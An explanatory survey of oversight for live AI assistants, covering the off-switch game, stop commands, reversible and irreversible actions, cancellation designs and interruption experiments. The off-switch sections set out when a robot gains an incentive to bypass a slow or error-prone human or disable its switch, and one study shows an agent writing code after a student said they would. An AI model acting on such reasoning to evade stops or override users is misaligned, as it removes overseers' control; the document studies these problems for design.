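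The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which may be positive or negative. It is built to maximise the human's benefit, but it doesn't know *U*. It has three moves:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields *U*.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
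- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the human wanting the email, with *U* = 4 if so and *U* = −16 if not. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the human blocks the harmful email. The robot gains 1.6 by letting itself be stopped.

In general, the gain from waiting, written Δ, is the smaller of two quantities. One is the expected benefit that the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the other is the expected harm that it would risk by acting at once:

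Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

Neither quantity can be negative, so if the human never errs, waiting is never the worse choice. It is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. By waiting, the robot learns whether *U* is positive without a penalty, and such information can't make a good decision-maker worse off. In the threshold rule, waiting is equivalent to asking a question with *q* set to zero.

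The robot has an incentive to wait for the human because it is uncertain whether its action is wanted. If the email is wanted with probability 0.99, the gain from waiting falls to 0.16. If the robot is certain, the gain is zero, and even a slight delay gives it a reason to bypass the human. The robot must also treat the human's decision as evidence about whether the action is wanted. If it models a stop as a random event, waiting amounts to choosing at random between acting and doing nothing, which on average is never better than choosing the better of the two.

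#### When the person errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate human error with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To model less extreme cases, they assume the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>), where *U* is the action's value to the human and *β* measures how error-prone the human is. At *β* = 0 every decision is correct, and as *β* grows the decisions become closer to random. Mistakes are most common when little is at stake.

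With *β* = 4, the human in the email example blocks 27 percent of wanted emails and allows 2 percent of unwanted ones. If the email is wanted with probability 0.9, waiting is still better, with an expected value of 2.6 compared with 2.0 for acting. At 0.95, acting is better, at 3.0 compared with 2.8 for waiting, because the expected loss from the human blocking a wanted email is now larger than the expected benefit of the human blocking an unwanted one.

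A second theorem covers robots whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| P(*C*)

Here *π*′ is how much the human's probability of allowing the action rises as *U* rises, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's responsiveness to what is at stake. The second grows with the robot's confidence and how often the human overrules it. The worst combination is a robot that is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes that such a robot has less reason to let itself be switched off.

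#### When the person answers late

The game has no time limit, but one is easy to add. Suppose the human decides correctly but responds in time in only half of cases. If the email needs approval, it isn't sent when the human doesn't respond in time, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8, less than the 2.0 from acting. If the email is sent unless the human vetoes it, waiting is worth 2.8, because every wanted email is sent and the human still blocks half of the unwanted ones.

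A machine that maximises expected benefit therefore has a reason to bypass a slow approver but not a slow vetoer, as long as the delay is harmless. However, a veto protects less than approval does, because it lets out half of the unwanted emails while approval lets out none.

#### What the result means for designers

A designer can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a robot's uncertainty, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from, as an assistant with dozens of tools does.

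The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If it had other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. This limitation applies to continuously acting assistants, which constantly receive other evidence of what the person wants.

Today's assistants are language models that don't explicitly calculate *U*, so the theorems are better read as design advice than as predictions of whether an assistant will obey. One alternative is to make obedience independent of the estimate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown command to a similar game and lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown. The robot should do neither, but should shut down safely on command and otherwise work effectively. The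 command is an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. In an assistant, the simplest version would be ordinary software outside the model that refuses all tool calls after a stop, even if the model is certain that the person is wrong.

### Pausing, taking over and changing a rule

Stopping an assistant is a crude form of control because it also ends the help. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses "intervention" to mean a temporary change after which the automation resumes. It sorts interventions into kinds that demand increasing mental effort from the person. The last column of the table applies the first four kinds to a live assistant.

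| Kind | Herrmann's example | In a live assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and resume | A driver halts automatic parking until a group of preschoolers has passed | "Hold on" while a colleague asks something |
| Take over | The driver steers past the unprotected soil around a tree | The person finishes the email and hands the next task back |
| Change a parameter | The driver makes the car turn back further from the obstacle, this time only | "Ask me before you send attachments during this call" |
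| Explore | A plant operator raises an alarm threshold and checks which earlier, correct warnings would have disappeared | The person checks which of last week's emails a new rule would have held back |

Of two more demanding kinds of intervention, one sets a rule for a future period and the other influences several connected processes at once. All of these interventions expire after a set time or a certain event, so the person doesn't have to remember to switch back. This would especially help with spoken instructions, since a remark like "don't ask me about these" could otherwise stay in force long after the person has forgotten saying it.

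Herrmann wants intervention to be an exception. If people have to correct a system routinely, the organisation should reconfigure or replace it. The interface should show selected parts of what the automation is doing, suggest possible interventions and make them quick to start, end and revise. Herrmann bases these recommendations on the literature and on examples, and does not test whether people use the options well.

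The parking examples are also easier than email because the driver can see where the car is. Taking over becomes difficult when the person's controls or knowledge no longer match what the machine has done. A remote-controlled arm built at MIT in the 1970s let the operator take control by pulling on a stick, but by then the stick and the arm were often in different positions, and the software needed a separate state to realign them. Likewise, somebody who says "I'll do it myself" needs to know whether the assistant has already attached the draft, addressed it or sent it.

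### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

When a person intervenes too late to prevent an action, their remaining options depend on the kind of action. Suppose an assistant arranges a dinner by adding an entry to the person's calendar, paying a deposit to the restaurant and sending Dana a message with the time and place.

- The calendar entry is **restorable**. Deleting it brings back the calendar as it was.
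- The payment is **compensable**. A refund offsets it, but the account may have been short of money in the meantime, and the restaurant may keep a fee.
- The message is **irreversible** once Dana has read it.

An action's class depends on details that an assistant can easily overlook. Creating a calendar entry also sends messages if the calendar automatically invites the guests. An email that the program holds for ten seconds before sending is still restorable during that time, so "undo send" is a veto window.

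*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two ways of controlling a computer can look equally capable but differ in how much damage one mistake does, how easily somebody can inspect it and whether they can undo it. A single mouse click may confirm a deletion, and one typed command can change many files, though the command usually leaves a clearer record. Designers therefore need to consider how the assistant will delete a file when they classify that action.

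*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats valid format, permission and reversibility as three independent guarantees, so a deposit may be correctly filled in and fully authorised but impossible to get back. It also describes a case between success and failure, in which the assistant sends the payment but never receives a reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice. A retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first payment didn't go through, if the service recognises duplicates, or if repeating the operation changes nothing. The same caution applies to undoing an action, such as by requesting a refund, because an assistant that gets no reply doesn't know what its request changed.

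### Sagas

In the 1980s, database researchers developed a systematic way to use compensating actions. A database system normally either completes every part of a transaction or restores the earlier state. This works badly for long transactions, which hold data that shorter ones need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones and letting other work run in between. Each step that may need reversing has a compensating transaction. The system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run the compensating transactions to amend what it did.

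Arranging the dinner could be a saga of three steps: add the calendar entry, pay the deposit, and message Dana. If the message fails, the system requests a refund and deletes the entry. The order matters because the system can't take back a message to Dana if it then fails to pay the deposit. Microsoft tells software developers to distinguish compensable steps from a pivot, the point after which compensation no longer applies. A live assistant could add the calendar entry without asking and request approval once, just before the pivot, instead of before each of the three steps.

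Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that compensation logic is specific to each application, that compensation doesn't necessarily return the data to their original state, and that it may itself fail. Developers should therefore make the compensating steps safe to repeat. Other work also runs between the steps of a plan, so somebody may act on the plan before it is finished, for example by declining another invitation because of the new calendar entry.

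A more serious limit for oversight is that a saga compensates automatically only when a step fails. If the assistant sends Dana the wrong file, the email program still reports success and the saga completes, so nothing triggers the compensating action unless somebody notices the mistake.

### Checking after execution

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the results of a model's code or commands than to check them before running them, which was the usual practice at the time. They conceded that checking the process may be better for an audit report. Their open-source program, GoEx, runs a model's actions first and leaves the user to recognise mistakes afterwards. This is safe only if the user can undo an action or the program limits the possible damage.

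GoEx offers two kinds of undo. With *reversal*, the language model writes an opposite operation, and the program can test the pair on a small copy of the data. With *versioning*, the program keeps the old state, for instance by holding a database transaction open until the user accepts it. Versioning guarantees that the old state can be restored, but it slows the system down. Reversal lets other users keep working, but it relies on the model to write the correct operation, which can be hard. For example, to reverse "send Slack message", the model may also need to specify how many messages to delete.

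Patil and colleagues used email as their hard case. GoEx can keep a copy of an email before deleting it, but it can't retrieve one it has sent. It uses permissions to limit the damage from such actions. A user can let the model read email but not send it, and GoEx can release only the credentials for the service the user's request mentions. That would keep an assistant out of the user's bank account, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending Dana the wrong file. Patil and colleagues argued for checking actions after execution and built working software for it, but they didn't measure how often users caught mistakes this way.

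They also suggested that online services offer a "dry run", which shows the result of an action without carrying it out. This would combine the advantages of both approaches, because the person could judge a concrete result while the action was still easy to stop. In a live task, the person would still need time to look at the result.

### Designs for live systems

With live systems, the person may also correct a request that the assistant is already carrying out. *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-duplex model that works in 160-millisecond slices and has separate channels for speech and actions. When the user interrupts, the model produces an interrupt label and falls silent within a few slices. But it can write only ten action tokens (short pieces of text) per slice, so a tool call may take several slices. In the training data, no later action ever breaks off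 a call that has begun, so the model learns to finish writing any call it starts.

Three designs from 2026 address this problem at different points: before a call runs, while it runs and after somebody has replaced it.

#### Holding back sensitive calls

Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, let an assistant start work before the speaker has finished, but only on steps that change nothing. Developers first sort the tools by hand into those that only read information and those that modify something. For "Send Dana the draft, no, the summary", the system would work as follows:

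1. At "Send Dana", it looks up Dana's address, which is a read-only step.
2. At "the draft", it prepares a call to send the draft but holds it back.
3. At "no, the summary", the model overwrites the held call with a new one under the same number. The old call never runs.
4. When the speech recogniser signals the end of the request and the model has no more changes to make, the system reaches its commit point and sends the summary.

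Processors treat memory in a similar way. They read ahead freely but delay writing until an instruction is final.

Hooper and colleagues tested the method with an OpenAI voice model on 500 tasks from each of two collections. On assistant tasks, such as those done on a laptop, the average delay fell from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds, and accuracy fell from 54.9 to 53.2 percent. On questions that need several searches, the delay fell from 4.5 to 3.6 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. Two small models they trained for the method became 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast.

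These tests simulated the timing of speech from written requests. When 24 contributors recorded requests in their own words, with hesitations and changes of mind, the advantage disappeared. On 177 recordings, one model's accuracy was 22.0 percent with the conventional method and 13.6 percent with the new one, and the other's was 19.2 and 15.3 percent. Both also became slower because they kept repeating actions. The models are tiny by current standards, and a stronger one might cope better, but the method is meant to handle such live corrections.

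The design guarantees that no sensitive call runs before the request seems complete. It treats the end of the utterance, rather than the person's approval, as the "final confirmation" that releases a call. If the person says "no, the summary" a second later, the call has already been released. A designer could add a veto window or an approval step before the release, but this would reduce the time saved.

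#### Cancelling calls that are already running

Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, take a greater risk. Their system starts even consequential calls early and cancels them if the speaker seems likely to change the request. It starts a call once three successive speech recognition results contain the same details. While the call runs, a small neural network uses pauses, wording and recognition confidence to estimate the probability that those details are wrong or will soon change. At the last moment when it can still cancel in time, the system compares two expected losses. It cancels if

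*C*<sub>stale</sub> · *p*<sub>bad</sub> > *C*<sub>cancel</sub> + *D* · (1 − *p*<sub>bad</sub>)

where *p*<sub>bad</sub> is the estimated probability that the details are wrong, *C*<sub>stale</sub> is the harm from an outdated call, *C*<sub>cancel</sub> is the expense of cancelling and *D* is the value of the work that a needless cancellation would throw away. If an outdated call wastes 16 minutes and both *C*<sub>cancel</sub> and *D* are 1 minute, the system cancels once *p*<sub>bad</sub> exceeds 0.12. It doesn't have to wait for the new details, so a hesitant "no, wait" can be enough.

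Hu and Wang compared this with simpler rules on three sets of recordings. ReCAST is their own set of synthetic speech, and its figures below come from the 1,200 recordings in which the speaker makes a correction. The other recordings are 100 from FDB-v3 and 2,145 from Audio2Tool. The percentages show how often at least one wrong or outdated call took effect.

| Rule | ReCAST | ReCAST, average delay | FDB-v3 | Audio2Tool |
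|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the speaker has finished | 0.58% | 8.7 s | 40.00% | 52.73% |
| Run the first guess, withdraw it if the details change | 50.00% | 3.5 s | 77.00% | 81.05% |
| Start after two matching results | 50.00% | 4.0 s | 65.00% | 62.91% |
| RASSG | 3.15% | 3.7 s | 57.00% | 54.65% |

On ReCAST, RASSG is nearly as fast as the rule that acts soonest and almost as safe as waiting. Most of that safety comes from cancelling outdated calls. With the same starting rule but no active cancellation, an outdated call took effect in 49.92 percent of recordings. Requiring a fourth matching result would have reduced RASSG's rate of such errors to 0.88 percent but added 0.8 seconds of delay.

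The second row is Hu and Wang's adaptation of the method by Hooper and colleagues, without the rule that holds back sensitive calls. With that rule, it would have behaved like the method in the first row in this experiment. RASSG is therefore faster than holding back sensitive calls, but no safer.

The results on the other two sets are much worse for every rule, mainly because the software misunderstood the request. On Audio2Tool, 96 percent of RASSG's harmful cases ended with a wrong interpretation and would have gone wrong even if the system had waited. No cancellation rule helps when the assistant mishears a request and never registers a correction. Where the final interpretation was correct, outdated calls fell from 20.10 percent when the system started after two matching results to 3.33 percent with RASSG.

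The tools were also simulated, and each had a fixed cancellation period that the system knew in advance. A hotel booking may have such a period, but many email services accept a message at once, after which it can't be cancelled. For such actions, holding back is still the only safe option of the two.

#### Revoking an old run's authority

Cancelling a request doesn't immediately end its effects. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. When they aborted requests in 18 trials, 170 tokens from the old run still reached the recipient after a new run had replaced it. In another test, the new run had to wait 3.21 seconds for the old one to reach a point where the server could stop it.

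Their system, RETIRE, gives each run a version number and lets only the current version deliver output. When an agent's instructions change, RETIRE goes through five stages:

1. It makes the new version current, so the server rejects anything that the old one still produces.
2. It stops the old version from starting more work and from changing shared memory.
3. It identifies which parts of the old computation are still valid, such as the model's processing of a document that both versions need.
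4. It starts the new version from those parts.
5. It clears away the rest of the old run in the background.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the order as "revoke first, preserve second". In paired tests, the new run's first output came a median of 17.1 percent sooner than after an ordinary abort and restart. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system delivered no outdated output.

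The first stage matters most for oversight because a stop takes effect before the old computation has ended. However, RETIRE controls only what leaves the model server. Revoking the old version blocks the tool call that sends the draft if the call is still queued there, but if the email program has already received the call, somebody has to deal with the email separately.

*DuplexAgent-RSI* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea one level higher, in the software that connects a live voice model to its background agents. A ledger records whether each task is running, completed, cancelled or replaced. In the paper's example, a user asks for the game Snake, then changes the request to Tetris. If the Snake program arrives late, the system records it but doesn't present it. This spares the user a confusing announcement, but it doesn't by itself remove files the agent created for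 Snake. A complete stop would have to silence the voice, block the old run's output and reverse any changes that run had already made.

### Why undo depends on noticing

All these designs respond to something the person says or does, and undo likewise depends on the person noticing the mistake. Let *d* be the probability that the person notices an unwanted action while they can still undo it, and let *c* be what the undo costs them in time and effort. The average loss from an unwanted action is then

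*dc* + (1 − *d*)*L*

because the person pays *c* if they catch the mistake and suffers the full loss *L* if they don't. This average takes the place of *L* in the threshold for acting.

Suppose a calendar entry saves 4 minutes if the person wants it, takes 1 minute to delete if they notice that it is wrong, and wastes 16 minutes if they don't. If the person catches half of the errors, a wrong entry wastes an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 8.5 minutes. The assistant should then add the entry only if the probability that the person wants it is at least 8.5/(8.5 + 4) = 0.68. The earlier threshold of 0.20 was for a person who catches every error.

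| Errors noticed in time (*d*) | Average loss from an unwanted entry | Act from |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 min | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.50 min | 0.38 |
| 75% | 4.75 min | 0.54 |
| 50% | 8.50 min | 0.68 |
| None | 16.00 min | 0.80 |

An assistant whose developers simply label the action "reversible" would use the first row. At a probability of 0.4, it would calculate that each entry saves the person 1 minute on average. If the person actually catches only half of the errors, each entry loses them 3.5 minutes on average. The assistant would also get little evidence of the problem, because people don't undo mistakes they haven't seen.

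If people notice only half of the errors, making undo instant and effortless would reduce the average loss only from 8.5 to 8 minutes. Raising the share of errors they notice to 75 percent would reduce it to 4.75 minutes.

A veto window and an undo button also protect less together than they seem to, because the same distraction can make a person miss both chances to intervene. Someone absorbed in other work may miss the announcement of an action and later miss the report of it. If a veto stops 42 percent of unwanted actions and an undo button catches half of unwanted actions, 29 percent should remain if the two checks are independent. More will remain if people who miss the announcement also tend to miss the report.

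A designer could raise *d* without adding interruptions by listing recent actions at the next breakpoint. This would work for the calendar entry, which the person can delete at any time before it misleads somebody, but usually not for a message that the email program holds for only ten seconds.

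## Experiments on people who are interrupted

Each announcement that helps a person notice an assistant's errors also distracts them from what they are doing, which may be checking the assistant's last action. Researchers were measuring how much interruptions disrupt people long before assistants could hold a conversation, usually by giving people a task on a screen and interrupting them at chosen moments.

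### What a few seconds can do

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 people work repeatedly through a fixed sequence of small decisions on a computer. Occasionally the task was interrupted, and participants had to type a few characters before continuing. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step took, doubled the rate of sequence errors, in which people resumed at the wrong step. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. People did not get worse at the steps themselves, which suggests that they lost their place but could still concentrate.

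A quick approval question may take about as long as the interruptions in these experiments. Suppose somebody is comparing the recipients of an email with a guest list when the assistant asks, "Shall I attach the summary?" They may answer correctly, return to the list and skip a name. Checking an assistant's work often means going through a list like this, so a question meant to prevent a mistake in one action can cause the person to miss a mistake in another.

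*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a fatal crash that followed an interruption. A Northwest Airlines crew was going through its preflight checklist in Detroit when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear. The crew never resumed the checklist and took off with the flaps in the wrong position. The controller was doing their job and the message was relevant, so an interruption can be dangerous even when its content is useful.

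People can also compensate for interruptions by working harder, so a developer who looks only at completion times could conclude that interruptions help. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer emails with and without interruptions. They finished sooner when interrupted, with no measurable change in quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

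An assistant's questions mostly concern the task at hand, and the evidence is divided on whether this makes them less disruptive. Mark and colleagues found that it made no difference whether an interruption belonged to the same context as the work. McFarlane cites an older experiment in which people remembered less about the interrupted task the more it resembled the interrupting one. Both results may hold, since the first concerns speed, quality and stress, and the second concerns memory. The form of the interruption may also matter. In a 1992 experiment that McFarlane also cites, on-screen messages disrupted data entry more than telephone calls or visitors did. This is a reason to be cautious about approval requests that appear on the screen where the person is working, though the evidence is a single experiment on data entry.

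### Waiting for a breakpoint

The harm an interruption does depends partly on when it comes. Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people short tasks such as adding, counting and reading, and interrupted them with news headlines or questions about the stock market. Everybody did the same amount of work, and only the timing of the interruptions varied. When interruptions came during a task instead of between tasks, people took 3 to 27 percent longer to complete the tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31 to 106 percent more annoyance.

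Most work has natural breaks within tasks as well as between them. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) divided tasks into steps and predicted the mental load at each point. Interruptions at different points had different effects on people's emotional state and on the social qualities they attributed to the system. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) compared interruptions at the boundaries with the lowest predicted load, at those with the highest, and at random moments. Interruptions at the low-load boundaries consistently caused less annoyance and a shorter resumption lag, the time people need to get back into the interrupted task.

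These predictions relied on a model of each task, which a live assistant rarely has. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) therefore tested whether software could find breakpoints in new tasks. Its statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but did poorly at distinguishing large ones from small ones. When the software held notifications until a breakpoint, people were less frustrated and reacted faster than when it delivered them immediately. The best breakpoint size for delivering a notification depended on how relevant the notification was to the work.

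Reaction time starts when the notification appears, so it leaves out the time the software spent waiting before then. Faster reactions therefore do not necessarily mean better control.

The threshold rule can express this trade-off. Suppose an interruption takes 3 minutes from somebody in the middle of a difficult paragraph and 1 minute at the end of it. The assistant is about to send an email, there is a 0.75 probability that the person wants it sent, and an unwanted email would waste 16 minutes. Waiting until the end of the paragraph to ask saves 2 minutes. If the email becomes irreversible before then, waiting loses an average of 4 minutes (0.25 × 16), assuming that the person would have caught the mistake. The assistant should therefore wait only if the chance of the email becoming irreversible first is below one half. If the email needs approval, the calculation changes, because delaying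 the question also delays the email.

### Letting the person choose the moment

Another approach lets people choose when to deal with an interruption. McFarlane compared it with three alternatives in an experiment with 36 people, most of them recruited from an engineering school. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce in three different places, so players often had several in the air at once. In each trial of four and a half minutes, players also received 80 small matching tasks, in which they had to pick a shape by its colour or form. Each matching task covered the whole game, which kept running.

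| Method | In the experiment | With a live assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The task covers the game as soon as it arrives | It asks at once |
| Negotiated | A flash of 150 milliseconds announces the task, and the player opens or hides it at will | It chimes and waits until the person responds |
| Mediated | Software holds tasks back while several jumpers are in the air | It estimates how busy the person is |
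| Scheduled | Waiting tasks appear every 25 seconds | It saves up questions for fixed times |

Negotiated interruption gave the best results overall, and players saved significantly more jumpers with it than with any other method. One player, for example, saved 80 of 118 jumpers without interruptions, 65 with negotiated ones, 46 with immediate or mediated ones and 39 with scheduled ones.

Negotiation slowed people's responses. With immediate interruption, people finished the matching tasks about as soon after the tasks arrived as when there was no game to play. The other three methods all delayed completion. Negotiation also let people put a task off until the trial ended, and the number of unfinished tasks differed significantly from that under immediate interruption. McFarlane calls immediate interruption's advantage in timeliness slight and recommends negotiation unless small delays are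 critical. For an assistant, a small delay would be critical if an email were about to be sent, but not if the question were about the wording of a draft.

The result for mediated interruption is discouraging for assistants that try to choose good moments to interrupt. McFarlane's mediator was crude, since it only counted jumpers, and a modern model might judge better. The mediator also gave no sign that tasks were waiting, whereas players in the negotiated version saw a flash as soon as a task arrived. Part of the benefit of negotiation may have come from knowing this. McFarlane also cites the objection that delegating interruptions to a mediator creates the new job of supervising it.

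An assistant could flash a signal as soon as it has something to report and hold the details until the person is ready, so the person can notice the report before having to judge it. In the experiment, every matching task mattered equally, so players lost little by not knowing what the flash stood for. A person with a real assistant would need to know whether they have five seconds or all afternoon to respond, and a signal that conveys this takes more attention than a blank flash.

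Negotiation also relies on people judging their own limits well. Before the game, the players rated their experience and their ability to handle interruptions, and none of these ratings correlated strongly with their performance. McFarlane thinks this is most likely because people can't report this ability accurately. If so, people may not choose good settings when a settings page asks how often the assistant may interrupt. They need less self-knowledge to decide when to handle each interruption as it arrives.

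### AI assistants that offer help unasked

Some experiments use a language model assistant that interrupts people to help them. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues had 18 computer science students write three small programs, with up to 30 minutes for each. The assistant, Codellaborator, had three versions, all using GPT-4. The prompt-only version only answered requests. The invisible agent also sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative. The visible agent did the same, but it also showed its cursor and a label such as "Thinking…", and let students hold separate conversations about particular lines of code.

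| Average per student or response | Prompt-only | Invisible agent | Visible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disrupted (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Aware of the AI's actions (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Time to take in a response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |

Both agents felt more disruptive than the assistant that waited for requests. Pu and colleagues conclude that the cursor and the separate conversations reduced disruption, and several students said the same, but the difference between the two agents' ratings could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Awareness matters more for control, and the invisible agent's initiative left students significantly less aware of what it was doing than they were with the prompt-only assistant. The visible agent's awareness rating fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

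Pu and colleagues count it as a gain that students took in responses faster, and they attribute this to the help arriving in context. The students could equally have been checking less. Half of them came to rely on the AI to write the code and acted as reviewers, and several worried that they no longer understood the program. One said the generated code looked very convincing. The time saved on reading did not make the tasks significantly shorter.

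The agents took the initiative 398 times. Students engaged with 53 percent of these offers, ignored or missed 35 percent, and were disrupted by the remaining 12 percent. Engagement was highest after a student pasted several lines (73 percent), wrote a comment (69 percent) or ran the program (67 percent). Running a program is a natural breakpoint, because the student has finished something and is waiting for the result. Responding to comments was riskier, because some students wrote them as notes to themselves and the agents treated them as instructions. Disruptions per interaction were about three times as frequent when students were writing code as when they were debugging.

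An assistant can also ask politely and still take control, as these agents did. If a student began writing a message to the agent, it cancelled its pending actions, but if the student edited the code, it carried on so that both could work at once. Some students then found the program changing while they were editing it. When the agent asked another student who should write an import statement, the student said they would. The agent replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line. The student could easily delete it, but in the same exchange about Dana's email, the agent would have sent the draft.

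#### Who sets the timer

One of Codellaborator's triggers was 30 seconds without activity, which the designers took as a sign that the student was stuck. Students said they were usually thinking and would rather have asked for help themselves. But Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) found in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* that people may like help triggered by inactivity when they set the delay themselves.

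The 66 participants solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free a red one. A third had no help. Another third could press a button to have the AI make a chosen number of moves. For the rest, the AI moved after a period of inactivity that the player had set before the puzzle began. Everyone started each puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent a second and 5 cents for each of the AI's moves. Both groups with help could stop the AI while it was moving.

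The two kinds of help led to similar progress, speed and spending. People with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness 5.0 out of 7, and people with the button rated it 4.1. This difference was not significant before adjustment (*p* = 0.10) but became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used (*p* = 0.03) or how far they had got (*p* = 0.04). With 22 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the similar performance doesn't prove that the timer is harmless. The timer group finished with significantly less money than the group without help.

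Players may have responded better to the timer because they chose the delay themselves, or because every idle second in the task cost money and they usually welcomed an offer of help. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group had a delay set by someone else. It does show that people can give up the choice of when help is offered without feeling that they have lost control, as long as they set the limits beforehand.

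The comments about the AI's moves are more troubling for oversight. The AI used a search method that always finds a shortest solution, so every move was correct, but eight of the 44 people who had its help doubted that it was useful. Some called the moves random or pointless, and one suspected that it chose wrong moves on purpose. These people had a simple board, time to look at it and a stop button, but they got no explanation of the moves. A person who can intervene in time may still stop the right action because they can't see what it is for.

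#### When help arrives at the right moment

The clearest differences in the experiments by Pu and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues were in ratings. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people answered correctly. Its 32 participants answered factual questions in an online survey while sensors recorded their mouse movements and their skin's electrical activity, which changes with arousal. The system used these signals to predict when someone was struggling and offered an explanation written by a language model. In one control condition, the system adapted its timing in the wrong direction, and in the other it adapted its timing at random.

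With well-timed help, accuracy rose from 41 to 62 percent, and the share of moments when people needed help but didn't get it fell from 50.9 to 22.9 percent. This is strong evidence that timing affects performance as well as mood. But the help contained information that people needed for the answer, so much of the gain probably came from giving them that information when they lacked it, rather than from avoiding a disturbance. The result therefore supports well-timed interjections more than it supports silence.

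Liu and colleagues also describe a weakness of leaving all initiative to the person. In earlier surveys, often fewer than 10 percent of respondents used optional explanations, and many had already misunderstood the question by the time help came. People don't ask about or undo mistakes they haven't noticed.

Other experiments found benefits from unasked help too. Luo and colleagues report that Chen and others built a proactive coding assistant that draws on the programmer's code and chat history, and found that such help can improve both productivity and the programmer's experience. Luo and colleagues also describe an experiment on people who looked for usability problems in software. These analysts preferred to receive suggestions immediately after a problem appeared, but their overall performance did not differ significantly whether suggestions came before, during or after it.

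### Speaking up and asking to speak

A spoken interjection competes with whatever the person is hearing or saying, and people judge its politeness as well as its timing. In *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) tried to improve both by copying how people interrupt somebody playing Tetris, which they had recorded in earlier experiments. Their adaptive agent spoke in quiet moments of the game, talked faster when the situation was urgent, rephrased its questions and sometimes began with "excuse me". The static agent read each question as written and deliberately avoided the quiet moments.

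Eighty people watched clips of both agents. They rated the adaptive agent's timing no better than the other's (2.22 out of 5 compared with 2.33) and its way of asking less appropriate (2.21 compared with 2.75). They also considered it less competent and less dependable. Edwards and colleagues suggest that its changing behaviour looked inconsistent to people who didn't know the reasons for it. This fits Shneiderman's demand for predictable visible behaviour.

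The experiment is weak evidence about today's assistants. The agents used the synthetic speech of the time, and the adaptive one changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which of them people disliked. The paper also words the second rating in two ways, once as whether the agent spoke appropriately and once as whether it spoke disruptively. Above all, the viewers judged the interruptions without playing Tetris themselves, and a player who is about to lose may value a quiet moment more than a spectator does.

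*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested a spoken assistant of the same name in 14 Zoom meetings, where small groups discussed a research paper, with 23 participants in all. The assistant had the paper's text and listened for facts that people misstated or couldn't supply. In the first part of each meeting, it waited for a silence and spoke. In the second, it raised a virtual hand and spoke only when the session leader said, "Go ahead, agent."

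On a scale where 5 is best, participants rated Jarvis 3.57 for not being intrusive when it spoke directly and 4.70 when it raised its hand. Its rating for not interrupting others rose from 3.83 to 4.57. Every group tried the direct-speech version first, so the ratings may have risen because people got used to the assistant. When Oh and colleagues asked participants which version they preferred, the raised hand also came out ahead, but less decisively, with 10 choosing it, 5 choosing direct speech and 8 saying it depended.

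Jarvis made 85 percent of its decisions to intervene within two turns of the problem, but asking for permission added a delay. After raising its hand, it waited a median of 6.5 seconds for permission. A tenth of the waits exceeded 50 seconds, mainly because people let the current speaker finish. The longest was 133 seconds, although Jarvis was designed to lower its hand after 60. Nine interventions expired before anybody responded.

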